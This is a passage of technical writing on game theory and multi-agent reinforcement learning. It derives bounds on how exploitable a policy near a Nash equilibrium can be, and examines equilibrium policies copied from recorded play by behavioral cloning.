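Let $\pi$ be the policy we want to assess and $\sigma$ a reference policy, usually an equilibrium. Both are stationary product policies. Player $j$'s policy distance in state $s$ is the L1 difference between its action probabilities, and $D_j$ is the largest such difference over states:

$$D_j(s)=\sum_{a_j}\big|\pi_j(a_j\mid s)-\sigma_j(a_j\mid s)\big|,\qquad D_j=\max_s D_j(s).$$

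Moving probability $\eta$ from one action to another gives an L1 distance of $2\eta$, so the distance is at most 2. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) instead uses total variation, which is half the L1 distance. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) uses the Euclidean (L2) distance. In a state with $|A_j|$ actions, the L1 distance is between 1 and $\sqrt{|A_j|}$ times the L2 distance.

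Many training methods control the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. Pinsker's inequality converts it to L1:

$$\|p-q\|_1\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)}.$$

Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a short proof. Ma splits the actions into two groups, those that $p$ chooses at least as often as $q$ and the rest. Grouping keeps the L1 distance the same and cannot increase the divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. If $p$ and $q$ give the first group probabilities $u$ and $v$, it remains to show that the divergence minus $2(u-v)^2$ is never negative. This difference and its slope in $u$ are both 0 at $u=v$, and its second derivative in $u$, $\frac{1}{u(1-u)}-4$, is never negative,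 so its minimum is 0.

The table shows these measures for two changes to the row player's policy in the running example. Each change moves probability 0.1 from one action to the other.

| Measure | At B: heads 0.6 instead of 0.5 | At A: enter 0.1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| KL from changed policy to reference | 0.0201 | infinite |
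| KL from reference to changed policy | 0.0204 | 0.105 |

At B, Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for both directions of the KL divergence, giving bounds of 0.201 and 0.202. At A, it gives a bound of 0.46 in one direction but no useful bound in the other, where the divergence is infinite because the reference policy never enters. Equilibria often give some actions probability 0, so the direction of the divergence matters.

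A game may have many equilibria, so we measure a policy's distance to the nearest one. Song, Lee and Yang (2023), in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?*, use the fact that in two-player zero-sum Markov games, each player has a set of optimal action distributions in each state, and the policies that are equilibria from every state are the combinations of these distributions. We can therefore find the nearest such equilibrium by finding the nearest optimal distribution for each player in each state. In the running example, any play at A is optimal and only fair coins are optimal at B, so the tested policy is at distance 0.2 from the nearest of these equilibria. If we only require an equilibrium from A, the distance is 0.

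In a general-sum game, each player's policy can belong to some equilibrium while the joint policy is not close to any. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, if the row player goes to the opera and the column player goes to football, their policies come from different equilibria. The nearest equilibrium to this pair is mixed, with each player going to its favourite event two thirds of the time, and each player's distance from it is 2/3. The bounds below therefore need one joint equilibrium that is close to all the players' policies at once.

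### How far a policy change can move a value

Suppose all the players switch from $\sigma$ to $\pi$. With two players, the change in the joint action probabilities in a state is

$$\pi_1\pi_2-\sigma_1\sigma_2=(\pi_1-\sigma_1)\,\pi_2+\sigma_1\,(\pi_2-\sigma_2).$$

If we take absolute values and sum over joint actions, the first term contributes $D_1(s)$, because $\pi_2$'s probabilities sum to 1, and the second contributes $D_2(s)$. With more players, we can replace one player's policy at a time in the same way. So the joint distribution changes by at most the sum of the players' changes:

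$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\sigma(\cdot\mid s)\|_1\le\sum_j D_j(s).$$

For example, if both players at A enter with probability 0.1 instead of 0, each has a distance of 0.2, and the joint distribution changes by 0.38.

We next need to know how these changes in action probabilities affect a player's value, including their effect on later states. Let $Q_i^\sigma(s,a)$ be player $i$'s value when all the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow $\sigma$ afterwards. In any state,

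$$V_i^\pi(s)-V_i^\sigma(s)=\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\sigma(a\mid s)\big)Q_i^\sigma(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V_i^\pi(s')-V_i^\sigma(s')\big).$$

The first term is the effect of using $\pi$ for one step and then returning to $\sigma$. The second is the same difference in values at the next state, discounted by one step. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly leaves a discounted sum of one-step effects along the path that $\pi$ follows. In terms of the occupancy measure, this is the performance difference lemma:

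$$V_i^\pi(\mu)-V_i^\sigma(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\sigma(a\mid s)\big)Q_i^\sigma(s,a).$$

The lemma is an exact identity. We can check it by starting at B and moving row from 50% heads to 60% while column always shows tails. If row returned to a fair coin after one step, column's later rewards would average zero, so column's $Q$-values are the current rewards, 1 against heads and −1 against tails. The inner sum is $0.1\times1+(-0.1)\times(-1)=0.2$, and multiplying by the horizon of 10 gives 2, the change in value we found before.

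With rewards in $[-1,1]$, no $Q$-value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The inner sum is therefore at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_jD_j(s)$, which gives

$$\big|V_i^\pi(\mu)-V_i^\sigma(\mu)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\sum_jD_j(s)\;\le\;\frac{\sum_jD_j}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The middle expression averages the distance over the states reached during play, and the last one replaces this average with the largest distance in any state. The horizon appears twice because play has about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which the action can differ, and each different action can affect all the rewards that follow.

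### The gain near an equilibrium

Player $i$'s deviation gain at $\pi$ is the player's best-response value against $\pi_{-i}$ minus the player's value under $\pi$. We can compare each of these two values with its counterpart at the equilibrium $\sigma$.

For the best-response value, fix any policy $\pi_i'$ for player $i$ and let only the other players switch from $\sigma_{-i}$ to $\pi_{-i}$. Player $i$'s own distance is then 0, so its value moves by at most $\sum_{j\ne i}D_j/(1-\gamma)^2$. This holds for every $\pi_i'$ at once. If every number in a list moves by at most some amount, so does the largest, and therefore

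$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{\pi_i',\sigma_{-i}}(\mu)+\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}D_j}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium, the maximum on the right is just $V_i^\sigma(\mu)$. Player $i$'s current value, $V_i^\pi(\mu)$, is at most $\sum_jD_j/(1-\gamma)^2$ below $V_i^\sigma(\mu)$. Adding the two changes gives

$$\delta_i(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\sum_{j\ne i}D_j+D_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

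The other players' distances count twice because their changes can both raise what player $i$ could earn by deviating and lower what it earns now. Player $i$'s own change can only lower what it earns now. If $\sigma$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium, we add $\varepsilon$ to the right-hand side. If $\sigma$ is an equilibrium from every state, the bound holds from every state.

Setting $\gamma=0$ turns this into a result about one-shot games. Balcan and Braverman state, as a well-known fact, that if each of two players' strategies is within total variation distance $\alpha$ of their strategy in a Nash equilibrium and payoffs lie in $[0,1]$, the pair is a $3\alpha$-Nash equilibrium. Our formula gives the same bound. Each L1 distance is at most $2\alpha$, so the formula gives $6\alpha$ for payoffs in $[-1,1]$ and $3\alpha$ for payoffs in $[0,1]$, which is half as wide a range.

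Suppose we store a two-player equilibrium with two actions per state and round the probabilities to two decimal places. Each L1 distance is then at most 0.01. With $\gamma=0.9$, neither player can gain more than $0.03\times100=3$, while the largest possible difference between two values is 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 300, but the largest possible difference is only 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. Rounding to four decimal places instead lowers the bound to 3.

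In general, the bound is useful only if $2\sum_{j\ne i}D_j+D_i$ is less than $2(1-\gamma)$. This condition is harder to satisfy with more players. If all players have the same distance $D$, the sum is $3D$ with two players and $9D$ with five.

The bound also means that if policies are proven to converge to an equilibrium, their exploitability must converge to 0. Giannou and colleagues study players who each follow the gradient of their own value, estimated from sampled episodes. They show that near an equilibrium satisfying a stability condition, the expected squared distance to it falls as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes, provided the policies stay nearby, which they do with high probability. The distance then shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, and the deviation gains shrink at least that fast. At this rate, a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many episodes. Equilibria in which every player's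 policy is deterministic are usually much easier to reach. A modified method reaches them exactly after finitely many updates, again with high probability, and the gains are then 0.

### Sharper bounds for zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, adding the general bounds for the two gains gives $3(D_1+D_2)/(1-\gamma)^2$. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, derive a bound on the duality gap that is three times smaller:

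$$\delta_1(\pi)+\delta_2(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D_1+D_2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The improvement is possible because the duality gap is the sum of the two one-sided exploitabilities, so each player's distance needs to be counted only once.

Their derivation also shows which states matter. Let $\sigma$ be an equilibrium from every state, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be player 1's value from joint action $a$ in state $s$ if both players follow $\sigma$ afterwards. Suppose player 1 plays a best response to $\pi_2$. By the performance difference lemma, the amount by which player 1 beats the game value $v$ is a sum of one-step advantages over the states that play visits. In state $s$, this advantage is at most

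$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a_1,a_2)\;-\;\max_{a_1}\sum_{a_2}\sigma_2(a_2\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a_1,a_2),$$

because the second maximum is the value of the game from $s$. The two maxima differ by at most $D_2(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Player 2's one-sided exploitability is therefore at most

$$e_2(\pi_2)\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d(s)\,D_2(s),$$

where $d$ is the occupancy measure when player 1 plays its best response to $\pi_2$. The same argument with the players exchanged bounds $e_1(\pi_1)$.

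We can tighten this further without much work. Since both $\pi_2$ and $\sigma_2$ sum to 1, adding a constant to all the $Q$-values in a state makes no difference to the argument. Only their spread matters. If $R(s)$ is half the difference between the largest and smallest entries of $Q^*(s,\cdot)$, then

$$e_2(\pi_2)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,D_2(s)\,R(s).$$

Cen and colleagues take rewards from $[0,1]$, so the spread is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $R(s)$ is at most half that. For rewards in this range, the argument here gives a constant half as large as theirs.

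They also give a Euclidean version, in which the duality gap is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S|\,(|A_1|+|A_2|)}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

times the L2 distance over all states and actions together. With 100 states and two actions per player, the square root is 20. Much of this factor comes from summing the errors in all the states instead of averaging them over the states that play visits.

They use this version to convert an earlier result by Wei and colleagues into a guarantee about the duality gap. Wei and colleagues had proved that a learning algorithm's policies approach the equilibrium set in Euclidean distance. Song and colleagues' algorithm approaches the set at a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, and by the same conversion the bound on the duality gap does too. In this conversion, the number of states and the horizon only logarithmically affect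 how many iterations are needed to reach a given gap.

### Games with a fixed number of steps

Ma proves a similar result for undiscounted games that last $H$ steps, with policies that may depend on the step. The games in question have $N$ players, and each player's reward adds up its interactions with the others, so rewards lie in $[-N,N]$ and values in $[-NH,NH]$. Ma's lemma bounds the change in $Q$-values by $NH$ times the sum, over the remaining steps, of the players' policy distances. If the distances are the same at every step, the change in a player's value is at most

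$$NH^2\sum_jD_j.$$

With rewards in $[-1,1]$, the factor $N$ drops out and $H^2$ takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. We can also use the fact that a different action at step $t$ affects only the $H-t+1$ rewards from then on. Adding these up gives $H(H+1)/2$ instead of $H^2$, or 55 instead of 100 for a ten-step game. The argument about best responses carries over unchanged, so near an equilibrium

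$$\delta_i(\pi)\le\tfrac12H(H+1)\Big(2\sum_{j\ne i}D_j+D_i\Big).$$

Ma measures distance by KL divergence in the main proof, and converts it to L1 for each player separately before adding the results. This introduces a factor of $\sqrt N$ that we can avoid. For product policies, the divergence between the joint distributions is the sum of the players' divergences, so we can apply Pinsker's inequality once, to the joint distribution:

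$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\sigma(\cdot\mid s)\|_1\le\sqrt{2\sum_j\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\,\Vert\,\sigma_j)}.$$

With nine players, this bound is three times smaller than Ma's.

### How loose the bound is at B

Suppose the running example starts at B. Row shows heads 60% of the time, so its distance from the equilibrium is 0.2, and column's distance is 0.

| Quantity for play from B | Value |
|---|---|
| Column's true gain, equal to the duality gap | 2 |
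| General bound on column's gain | 40 |
| Zero-sum bound on the duality gap | 20 |
| Ceiling from the reward range | 20 |
| Zero-sum bound using the spread $R(B)$ | 2 |

The general bound is 20 times the true gain and twice the largest possible gain. A factor of 10 arises because the bound assumes that one wrong action could lose a full horizon of rewards. At B, a wrong action affects only the current step's reward, because play stays at B whatever the players do and the equilibrium value from there is 0. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the bound counts row's distance twice, although row's bias changes only column's best-response value, raising it by 2. Column's current value stays at 0 because column still plays a fair coin.

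Using the actual spread of $Q$-values removes both losses. At equilibrium these values are 1 and −1, so $R(B)=1$ and the bound is $10\times0.2\times1=2$, which equals the true gap. But this requires knowing $Q^*$, and a bound is usually unnecessary once $Q^*$ has been computed for the whole game.

### A game that reaches the squared horizon

The general bound can still be almost exact. In one example, a traveller crosses a river at every step by either the left or the right bridge. At each step, a saboteur damages the left bridge with probability 0.001, the right with probability 0.001, and neither otherwise. The traveller gets a reward of 1 for a safe crossing. Crossing a damaged bridge moves the traveller to an absorbing state and gives a reward of −1 at that step and every later one. The saboteur always gets 0.

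Always going left is an equilibrium strategy for the traveller, because the bridges are equally risky and the saboteur has nothing to gain by deviating. If the saboteur instead damages the left bridge with probability 0.002 and never damages the right, its policy is at an L1 distance of 0.002 from the equilibrium. The traveller could then avoid all risk by going right.

If the traveller faces a probability $h$ of disaster at each step, its value falls short of the maximum by some amount $g$. With probability $h$, disaster strikes now and costs $2/(1-\gamma)$. Otherwise the traveller faces the same shortfall one step later. So

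$$g=h\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+(1-h)\,\gamma g,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g=\frac{2h}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma h)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $h=0.002$, the traveller gains 0.393 by switching bridges, just under the general bound of $2\times0.002\times100=0.4$. If the traveller lost only that step's reward at a damaged bridge and then continued the journey, the gain would be 0.04.

This example also shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. The saboteur's change makes the left bridge worse and the right bridge better, by about 0.2 each. If the traveller also errs by driving into the river with probability 0.001, with the same permanent loss, its gain from a best response rises to 0.584, against a bound of 0.6. So for small errors, neither the squared horizon nor the weights on the players' distances can be improved in general.

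Lengthening the horizon lets the traveller gain much more from the same error. In the version without driving into the river, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the traveller's gain from 0.39 to 33 and the bound from 0.4 to 40. The gap between them widens because the traveller is now fairly likely to meet a damaged bridge within the horizon, and the disaster can happen only once.

The same idea gives a sharper bound on value changes for larger errors. Run $\pi$ and $\sigma$ side by side, with shared random numbers that make them choose the same joint action as often as possible. If $D$ is the largest L1 distance between their joint action distributions, they differ with probability at most $D/2$ at each step. Until they first differ, both runs receive the same rewards, and afterwards the difference is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

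$$\big|V_i^\pi(\mu)-V_i^\sigma(\mu)\big|\;\le\;\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma+\tfrac12\gamma D\big)}.$$

This bound never exceeds the ceiling. For tiny $D$ it is close to the earlier bound of $D/(1-\gamma)^2$, but for $D=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$ it is 10.5 instead of 20.

A real game may behave more like B or more like the bridges, depending on whether players can recover from mistakes. A poker player who bluffs slightly too often or too rarely loses about the same amount in each hand if the players start every hand afresh, but a chess player who blunders slightly too often may lose the whole game. The policy distance is the same in both cases, so the general bound has to allow for the worse one.

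### When the row player sometimes enters at A

The tested policy is an exact equilibrium from A. If the row player instead enters at A with probability 0.1, perhaps because its training method adds random actions, its policy differs from the tested one only at A, by a distance of 0.2. The column player's gain from A then rises from 0 to 0.18, as we saw earlier.

The general bound is again 40, as it was for the distance of 0.2 at B, although the true gain there was 2. To see where 0.18 comes from, compare the new policy with a different equilibrium, in which row also enters with probability 0.1 but tosses a fair coin at B. The two policies differ only at B, by 0.2. When column plays its best response, B has an occupancy of $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. The zero-sum bound that uses occupancy and spread is then

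$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(B)\,D_1(B)\,R(B)=10\times0.09\times0.2\times1=0.18,$$

which is exact. This bound needs a reference policy that is an equilibrium from every state, which the tested policy is not.

Giannou and colleagues' formula for the policy gradient has the same structure. The slope of a player's value with respect to the probability of an action in a state is the discounted number of visits to that state times the action's $Q$-value. Each factor is at most the horizon, so the squared horizon appears here too. If play never reaches B, row's slope there is 0, so gradient training from A does not correct row's bias.

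The perturbation bound is continuous in the policy distance, so a small change in row's policy cannot suddenly make an unnoticed flaw at B highly exploitable. If row enters with probability $x$, column's gain from A is $1.8x$. If row always showed heads at B, the gain would be $9x$, or 0.9 at a 10% chance of entering, so exploitability would rise five times as fast as row entered more often.

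## When the policies agree only on the states seen in data

The general bound in the previous section uses the largest policy distance over all states. We rarely know that distance for policies copied from recorded play, because the records contain only the states that the original players reached. A player who deviates from the copied policy may lead the game to states outside the records. A copy can therefore match equilibrium play perfectly in the data and still be highly exploitable.

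### What copying controls

Imitation learning trains policies to reproduce an expert's behavior from examples, which is useful when nobody can write down the rewards. Here the expert is a joint policy $\sigma$ that is a Nash equilibrium, and $\pi$ is the product policy learned from it. The simplest method is behavioral cloning. In a game with few states, it sets $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ to the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which player $i$ chose $a$. States with no recorded visits need a default, and *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives every action there the same probability.

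Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study how exploitable a copy can be when we know its imitation error. The behavioral cloning error averages each player's policy distance over the states the expert visits, and takes the worst player:

$$\varepsilon_{BC}=\max_j\sum_s d^\sigma_\mu(s)\,D_j(s).$$

Other methods match occupancy measures, either for states alone or for states and joint actions together. Their errors are

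$$\varepsilon_{S}=\sum_s\big|d^\pi_\mu(s)-d^\sigma_\mu(s)\big|,\qquad \varepsilon_{SA}=\sum_{s,a}\big|d^\pi_\mu(s)\pi(a\mid s)-d^\sigma_\mu(s)\sigma(a\mid s)\big|.$$

Both $\varepsilon_{BC}$ and $\varepsilon_{SA}$ bound the value gap, $\max_i\,[V_i^\sigma(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)]$, which is the most that any player loses if everyone uses the copy. The state-only error $\varepsilon_S$ does not bound it, because rewards also depend on the actions. A value is the average reward under the occupancy measure times the effective horizon, so the value gap is at most $\varepsilon_{SA}/(1-\gamma)$. For behavioral cloning, the performance difference lemma with the expert's occupancy measure gives a bound of $n\varepsilon_{BC}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With two players, $\varepsilon_{BC}=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, no player loses more than 2.

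With a single player, the expert is optimal, so the copy's shortfall in value is exactly its deviation gain. With several players, a small value gap only means that the copy performs nearly as well as the expert when everyone follows it. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an app that recommends routes to drivers. If one driver ignores the app, whether that driver gains depends on what the app recommends to the others, in traffic that may never have occurred in its training data.

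They split the gain from a deviation $\pi_i'$ into three parts:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}-V_i^\pi=\underbrace{\big[V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi_i',\sigma_{-i}}\big]}_{\text{copying errors met by the deviator}}+\underbrace{\big[V_i^{\pi_i',\sigma_{-i}}-V_i^\sigma\big]}_{\text{gain against the expert}}+\underbrace{\big[V_i^\sigma-V_i^\pi\big]}_{\text{loss in value}}.$$

The gain against the expert is at most 0 because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium, and the loss in value is at most the value gap. The remaining term depends on the copying errors in the states that the deviator reaches, which the expert may never have visited.

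### Exact copies that are not equilibria

Suppose the copy matches the expert's state-action occupancy exactly, so that $\varepsilon_{SA}=0$. In every state the expert visits, the probability of a joint action is the share of time spent taking that action in that state, divided by the share of time spent in the state. Both shares are the same for the copy and the expert, so their policies agree there. If the expert visits every state, the copy is identical to the expert and its Nash gap is 0. Bergerault and colleagues prove this and show that neither the exact match nor the full coverage of states can be dropped.

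Matching only the expert's state occupancy does not guarantee a small Nash gap, even with full coverage. When the running example starts at B, play stays at B whatever the players do, so every policy has the same state occupancy as the expert. One such policy has the row player always show heads, which lets the column player gain 10. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which the players want to choose the same action. Policies that always choose different actions visit the states exactly as often as the expert does, but their Nash gap is at least $\frac{5}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this lower bound is 16.7, and the largest possible gap is 20.

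The example for unvisited states adapts a game from Tang and colleagues. Two players each choose between actions 1, 2 and 3, and always receive the same reward. From the start state, one joint action leads to a fork. From the fork, one joint action leads to a chain of states that give a reward of 1 at every step. Any other joint action leads to a branch where the reward is always 0.

| State | Joint action that leads towards the reward | Expert plays | Copy plays |
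|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Fork | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

The expert and the copy both go straight to the branch with no reward and agree on every state along it. Their state-action occupancies are therefore identical, and no amount of data would distinguish them.

The expert is an equilibrium because player 2 cannot reach the fork alone, and player 1, who can reach it by choosing action 2 at the start, gets nothing there. The reward also requires player 2 to choose action 1, and the expert's player 2 chooses 3. The copy's player 2 chooses 1 at the fork, so player 1 can choose action 2 twice and collect a reward of 1 at every step from the third onwards, for a discounted total of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. This is 8.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 98 at $\gamma=0.99$. In Tang and colleagues' undiscounted version with $H$ steps, the gain is $H-2$.

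The discounted version by Bergerault and colleagues also gives a reward of 1 at the fork. Player 1 could then gain $\gamma$ by deviating from the expert, so the expert would not be an equilibrium. The argument works with the original rewards.

Since the players share their rewards in this game, player 1's deviation would also help player 2. In a zero-sum game, the same kind of gap is a loss for the other player. In the running example from A, consider an expert whose row player always enters and whose column player stays out, where both would toss fair coins at B. These policies form an equilibrium whose play never reaches B. If the copy's row player always shows heads at B, the column player can enter, always show tails, and win 9.

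Equal probabilities in unseen states would have been the right default here, but only because matching pennies has a uniform equilibrium. If matching on heads had a higher payoff than matching on tails, this default would be wrong too.

Knowing the rules of the game can help in Tang and colleagues' example. Most joint actions at the fork lead back to states where the expert's play was recorded, so a learner could choose one that still leads there if one player deviates. This doesn't work in Freihaut and colleagues' zero-sum game, where every joint action in the unseen state leads to a different new state. They prove that for any method that learns only from recorded play, there is a game of this kind where the players' gains add up to at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ on average, even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities.

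### When the data cover a state only rarely

The guarantee for full coverage also requires the copy to be exact. Suppose the expert's column player enters at A with a small probability, while row still always enters and both toss fair coins at B. This is still an equilibrium, and the data now include some play at B. The table shows the results for a copy that matches the expert except that its row player always shows heads at B.

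| How often column enters in the data | $\varepsilon_{BC}$ | Largest ratio of a deviating column player's time at B to the expert's | Column's gain against the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | infinite | 9 |
| 1% of games | 0.009 | 100 | 9 |
| 10% of games | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |
| Every game | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The value gap is 0 in every row of the table, because row's mistake doesn't change the expected payoff when column plays a fair coin. When column enters in 1% of games, the average error can be below 0.01 even with a gain of 9. So although perfect copying would guarantee an equilibrium here, an almost perfect copy may be as exploitable as one trained without any data from B.

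Bergerault and colleagues also study the most favorable case, which is the smallest Nash gap among all policies at exactly distance $\varepsilon_{SA}$ from some equilibrium of a known game. They prove that computing this gap is PPAD-hard, even for one-shot games between two players. Their proof uses the smallest gap to find which actions an equilibrium needs, by making one action's payoffs very bad and checking whether the gap rises. A linear program can then find the probabilities of those actions, so computing the smallest gap quickly would also let us find equilibria quickly.

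This hardness matters less in practice because, if we know the game and have a particular copy, we can compute the copy's Nash gap directly by solving one decision process per player. The result only rules out a fast way to get a tight lower bound from the error alone. Someone deciding whether to deploy the copy would care more about an upper bound anyway.

### Dominant strategies

An upper bound based on $\varepsilon_{BC}$ needs some further assumption about the game. The strongest one that Bergerault and colleagues consider is that each expert policy $\sigma_i$ is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to every policy the others could use. Then player $i$'s best deviation from the copy is simply to return to $\sigma_i$, so its gain is

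$$\delta_i(\pi)=\big[V_i^{\sigma_i,\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\sigma(\mu)\big]+\big[V_i^\sigma(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)\big].$$

Both brackets compare some policy with the expert, so we can apply the performance difference lemma to each with the expert's occupancy measure. The left bracket involves only the errors of the other $n-1$ players and the right bracket involves everyone's. Together they give

$$\delta_i(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{(2n-1)\,\varepsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\le\;\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

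With two players, the sharper form of the bound is three times the error times the squared horizon, like the general bound in the previous section. But here the error is an average over the expert's states, so we can estimate it from data, while the general bound uses the maximum over all states.

The squared horizon still makes the bound weak. For two players and $\varepsilon_{BC}=0.01$, the simpler form gives 4 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible gain is 20. At $\gamma=0.99$ it gives 400, which exceeds the largest possible gain of 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. An error of 0.01 is realistic, since Bergerault and colleagues describe it as achievable with tens of thousands of examples in small games. To guarantee a gain of at most 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, the error would have to be 0.000025, or one wrong action in 80,000 steps.

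Dominance is also a very demanding assumption. Defecting is dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but rock-paper-scissors, matching pennies and Battle of the Sexes have no dominant strategy. The prisoner's dilemma can itself lose its dominant strategy when it is repeated and the state records the last moves, because always defecting can be a poor choice against an opponent who cooperates only after cooperation. If every player has a dominant policy, no player needs to predict the others to choose well, and the game is almost a set of separate single-agent problems.

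### Best responses that change gradually

Bergerault and colleagues relax dominance by allowing best responses to change, as long as they change little when the others make small errors. Let $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ be a function with the following property for every player $i$. If the others' joint policy is within $\varepsilon$ of $\sigma_{-i}$, then every best response to it is within $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ of $\sigma_i$. Both distances are L1 distances averaged over the expert's states. The same argument as before then gives

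$$\delta_i(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{BC}+\kappa(\varepsilon_{BC})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With three or more players, the errors of the other players add up, so the proof actually supports $\kappa((n-1)\varepsilon_{BC})$.

If $\kappa$ is always 0, the bound is the same as the one for dominant strategies. $\kappa=2$ is always valid because no L1 distance exceeds 2, but it makes the bound larger than the largest possible gain. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no smaller $\kappa$ holds for all games in which exact copying guarantees an equilibrium, so we have to find $\kappa$ for the particular game.

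The bound is informative only if $2n\varepsilon_{BC}+\kappa$ is below $2(1-\gamma)$, which is a strict requirement on $\kappa$. With two players and $\varepsilon_{BC}=0.01$, this means that $\kappa$ must be below 0.16 at $\gamma=0.9$, and at $\gamma=0.99$ it would have to be negative.

The condition also fails at most equilibria in which players randomise. A player who mixes between two actions must be indifferent between them, so choosing either one every time is also a best response. At B, for example, always showing tails is a best response to a fair coin, and its distance from column's own fair coin is 1. So $\kappa$ is 1 even when the others make no errors, and the bound for a perfect copy is 100, although its true gap is 0. In general, $\kappa$ is at least the share of time that the expert spends in states where player $i$ randomises, since we can pick a best response that always takes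 one of the player's less likely actions there. If that share is above 20% at $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is useless. It therefore can't be used for poker and most other games where players need to be unpredictable.

Adding a bonus for randomness to the rewards can make best responses change gradually. Suppose each player at B receives a bonus equal to a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. When row shows heads 60% of the time, column's best response without the bonus is to show tails every time. With the bonus, column's best response is to show tails about 60% of the time at $\tau=1$ and about 98% at $\tau=0.1$. The distance from a fair coin is 0.2 in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

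Bergerault and colleagues tested this in a game of tag on a 2×3 grid with $\gamma=0.8$. They computed the equilibrium with the entropy bonus, added random noise to it in every state to simulate copying errors, and estimated $\kappa$ from the best responses. Higher temperatures gave lower $\kappa$, and at a fixed temperature $\kappa$ and the Nash gap tended to rise together. But players with an entropy bonus use every action with some probability, so they visit many states that an ordinary expert would avoid. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when states are missing from the data. The bonus also changes the game, and an equilibrium of the changed game may be exploitable in the original one. Bergerault and colleagues warn that a lower $\kappa$ doesn't necessarily mean a lower Nash gap.

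### Covering one player's deviations

Another approach is to assume that the data cover the states a deviating player could reach, rather than to assume anything about how best responses change. Tang and colleagues begin with a strong version of this assumption, that the expert spends at least a share $\beta$ of its time in every state. They show that the Nash gap after behavioral cloning is then at most of order $\varepsilon uH/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the cloning error, $H$ is the number of steps and $u$ is the most that a single wrong step can reduce a player's return. They also give a game in which the gap is this large. With 100 states, $\beta$ is at most 0.01, so dividing by $\beta$ makes the bound at least 100 times larger. Good experts usually avoid many states altogether, in which case $\beta$ is 0.

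Freihaut and colleagues need less. In a two-player zero-sum game, they let one player switch to a best response against the copy while the other keeps its expert policy. They then find the largest ratio between how often this pair visits a state and how often the expert pair does. Adding the ratios for the two players gives a concentrability coefficient $C$, and changing the state distribution as in the earlier section on norms gives

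$$\delta_1(\pi)+\delta_2(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The coefficient $C$ ignores states that only a joint deviation can reach. If both experts stay out at A in the running example, neither player can reach B alone, and $C$ is 2, its smallest possible value. This correctly indicates that copying the expert is safe when play starts at A, whereas the coefficient over all joint policies is infinite for the same data. If the expert's row player always enters and the column player never does, $C$ can be infinite, and copying is dangerous.

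Freihaut and colleagues also bound the cloning error itself in terms of the number of recorded games, $N$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the sum of the two gains is at most

$$C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,A_{\max}\log^2(2|S|/\eta)}{N}},$$

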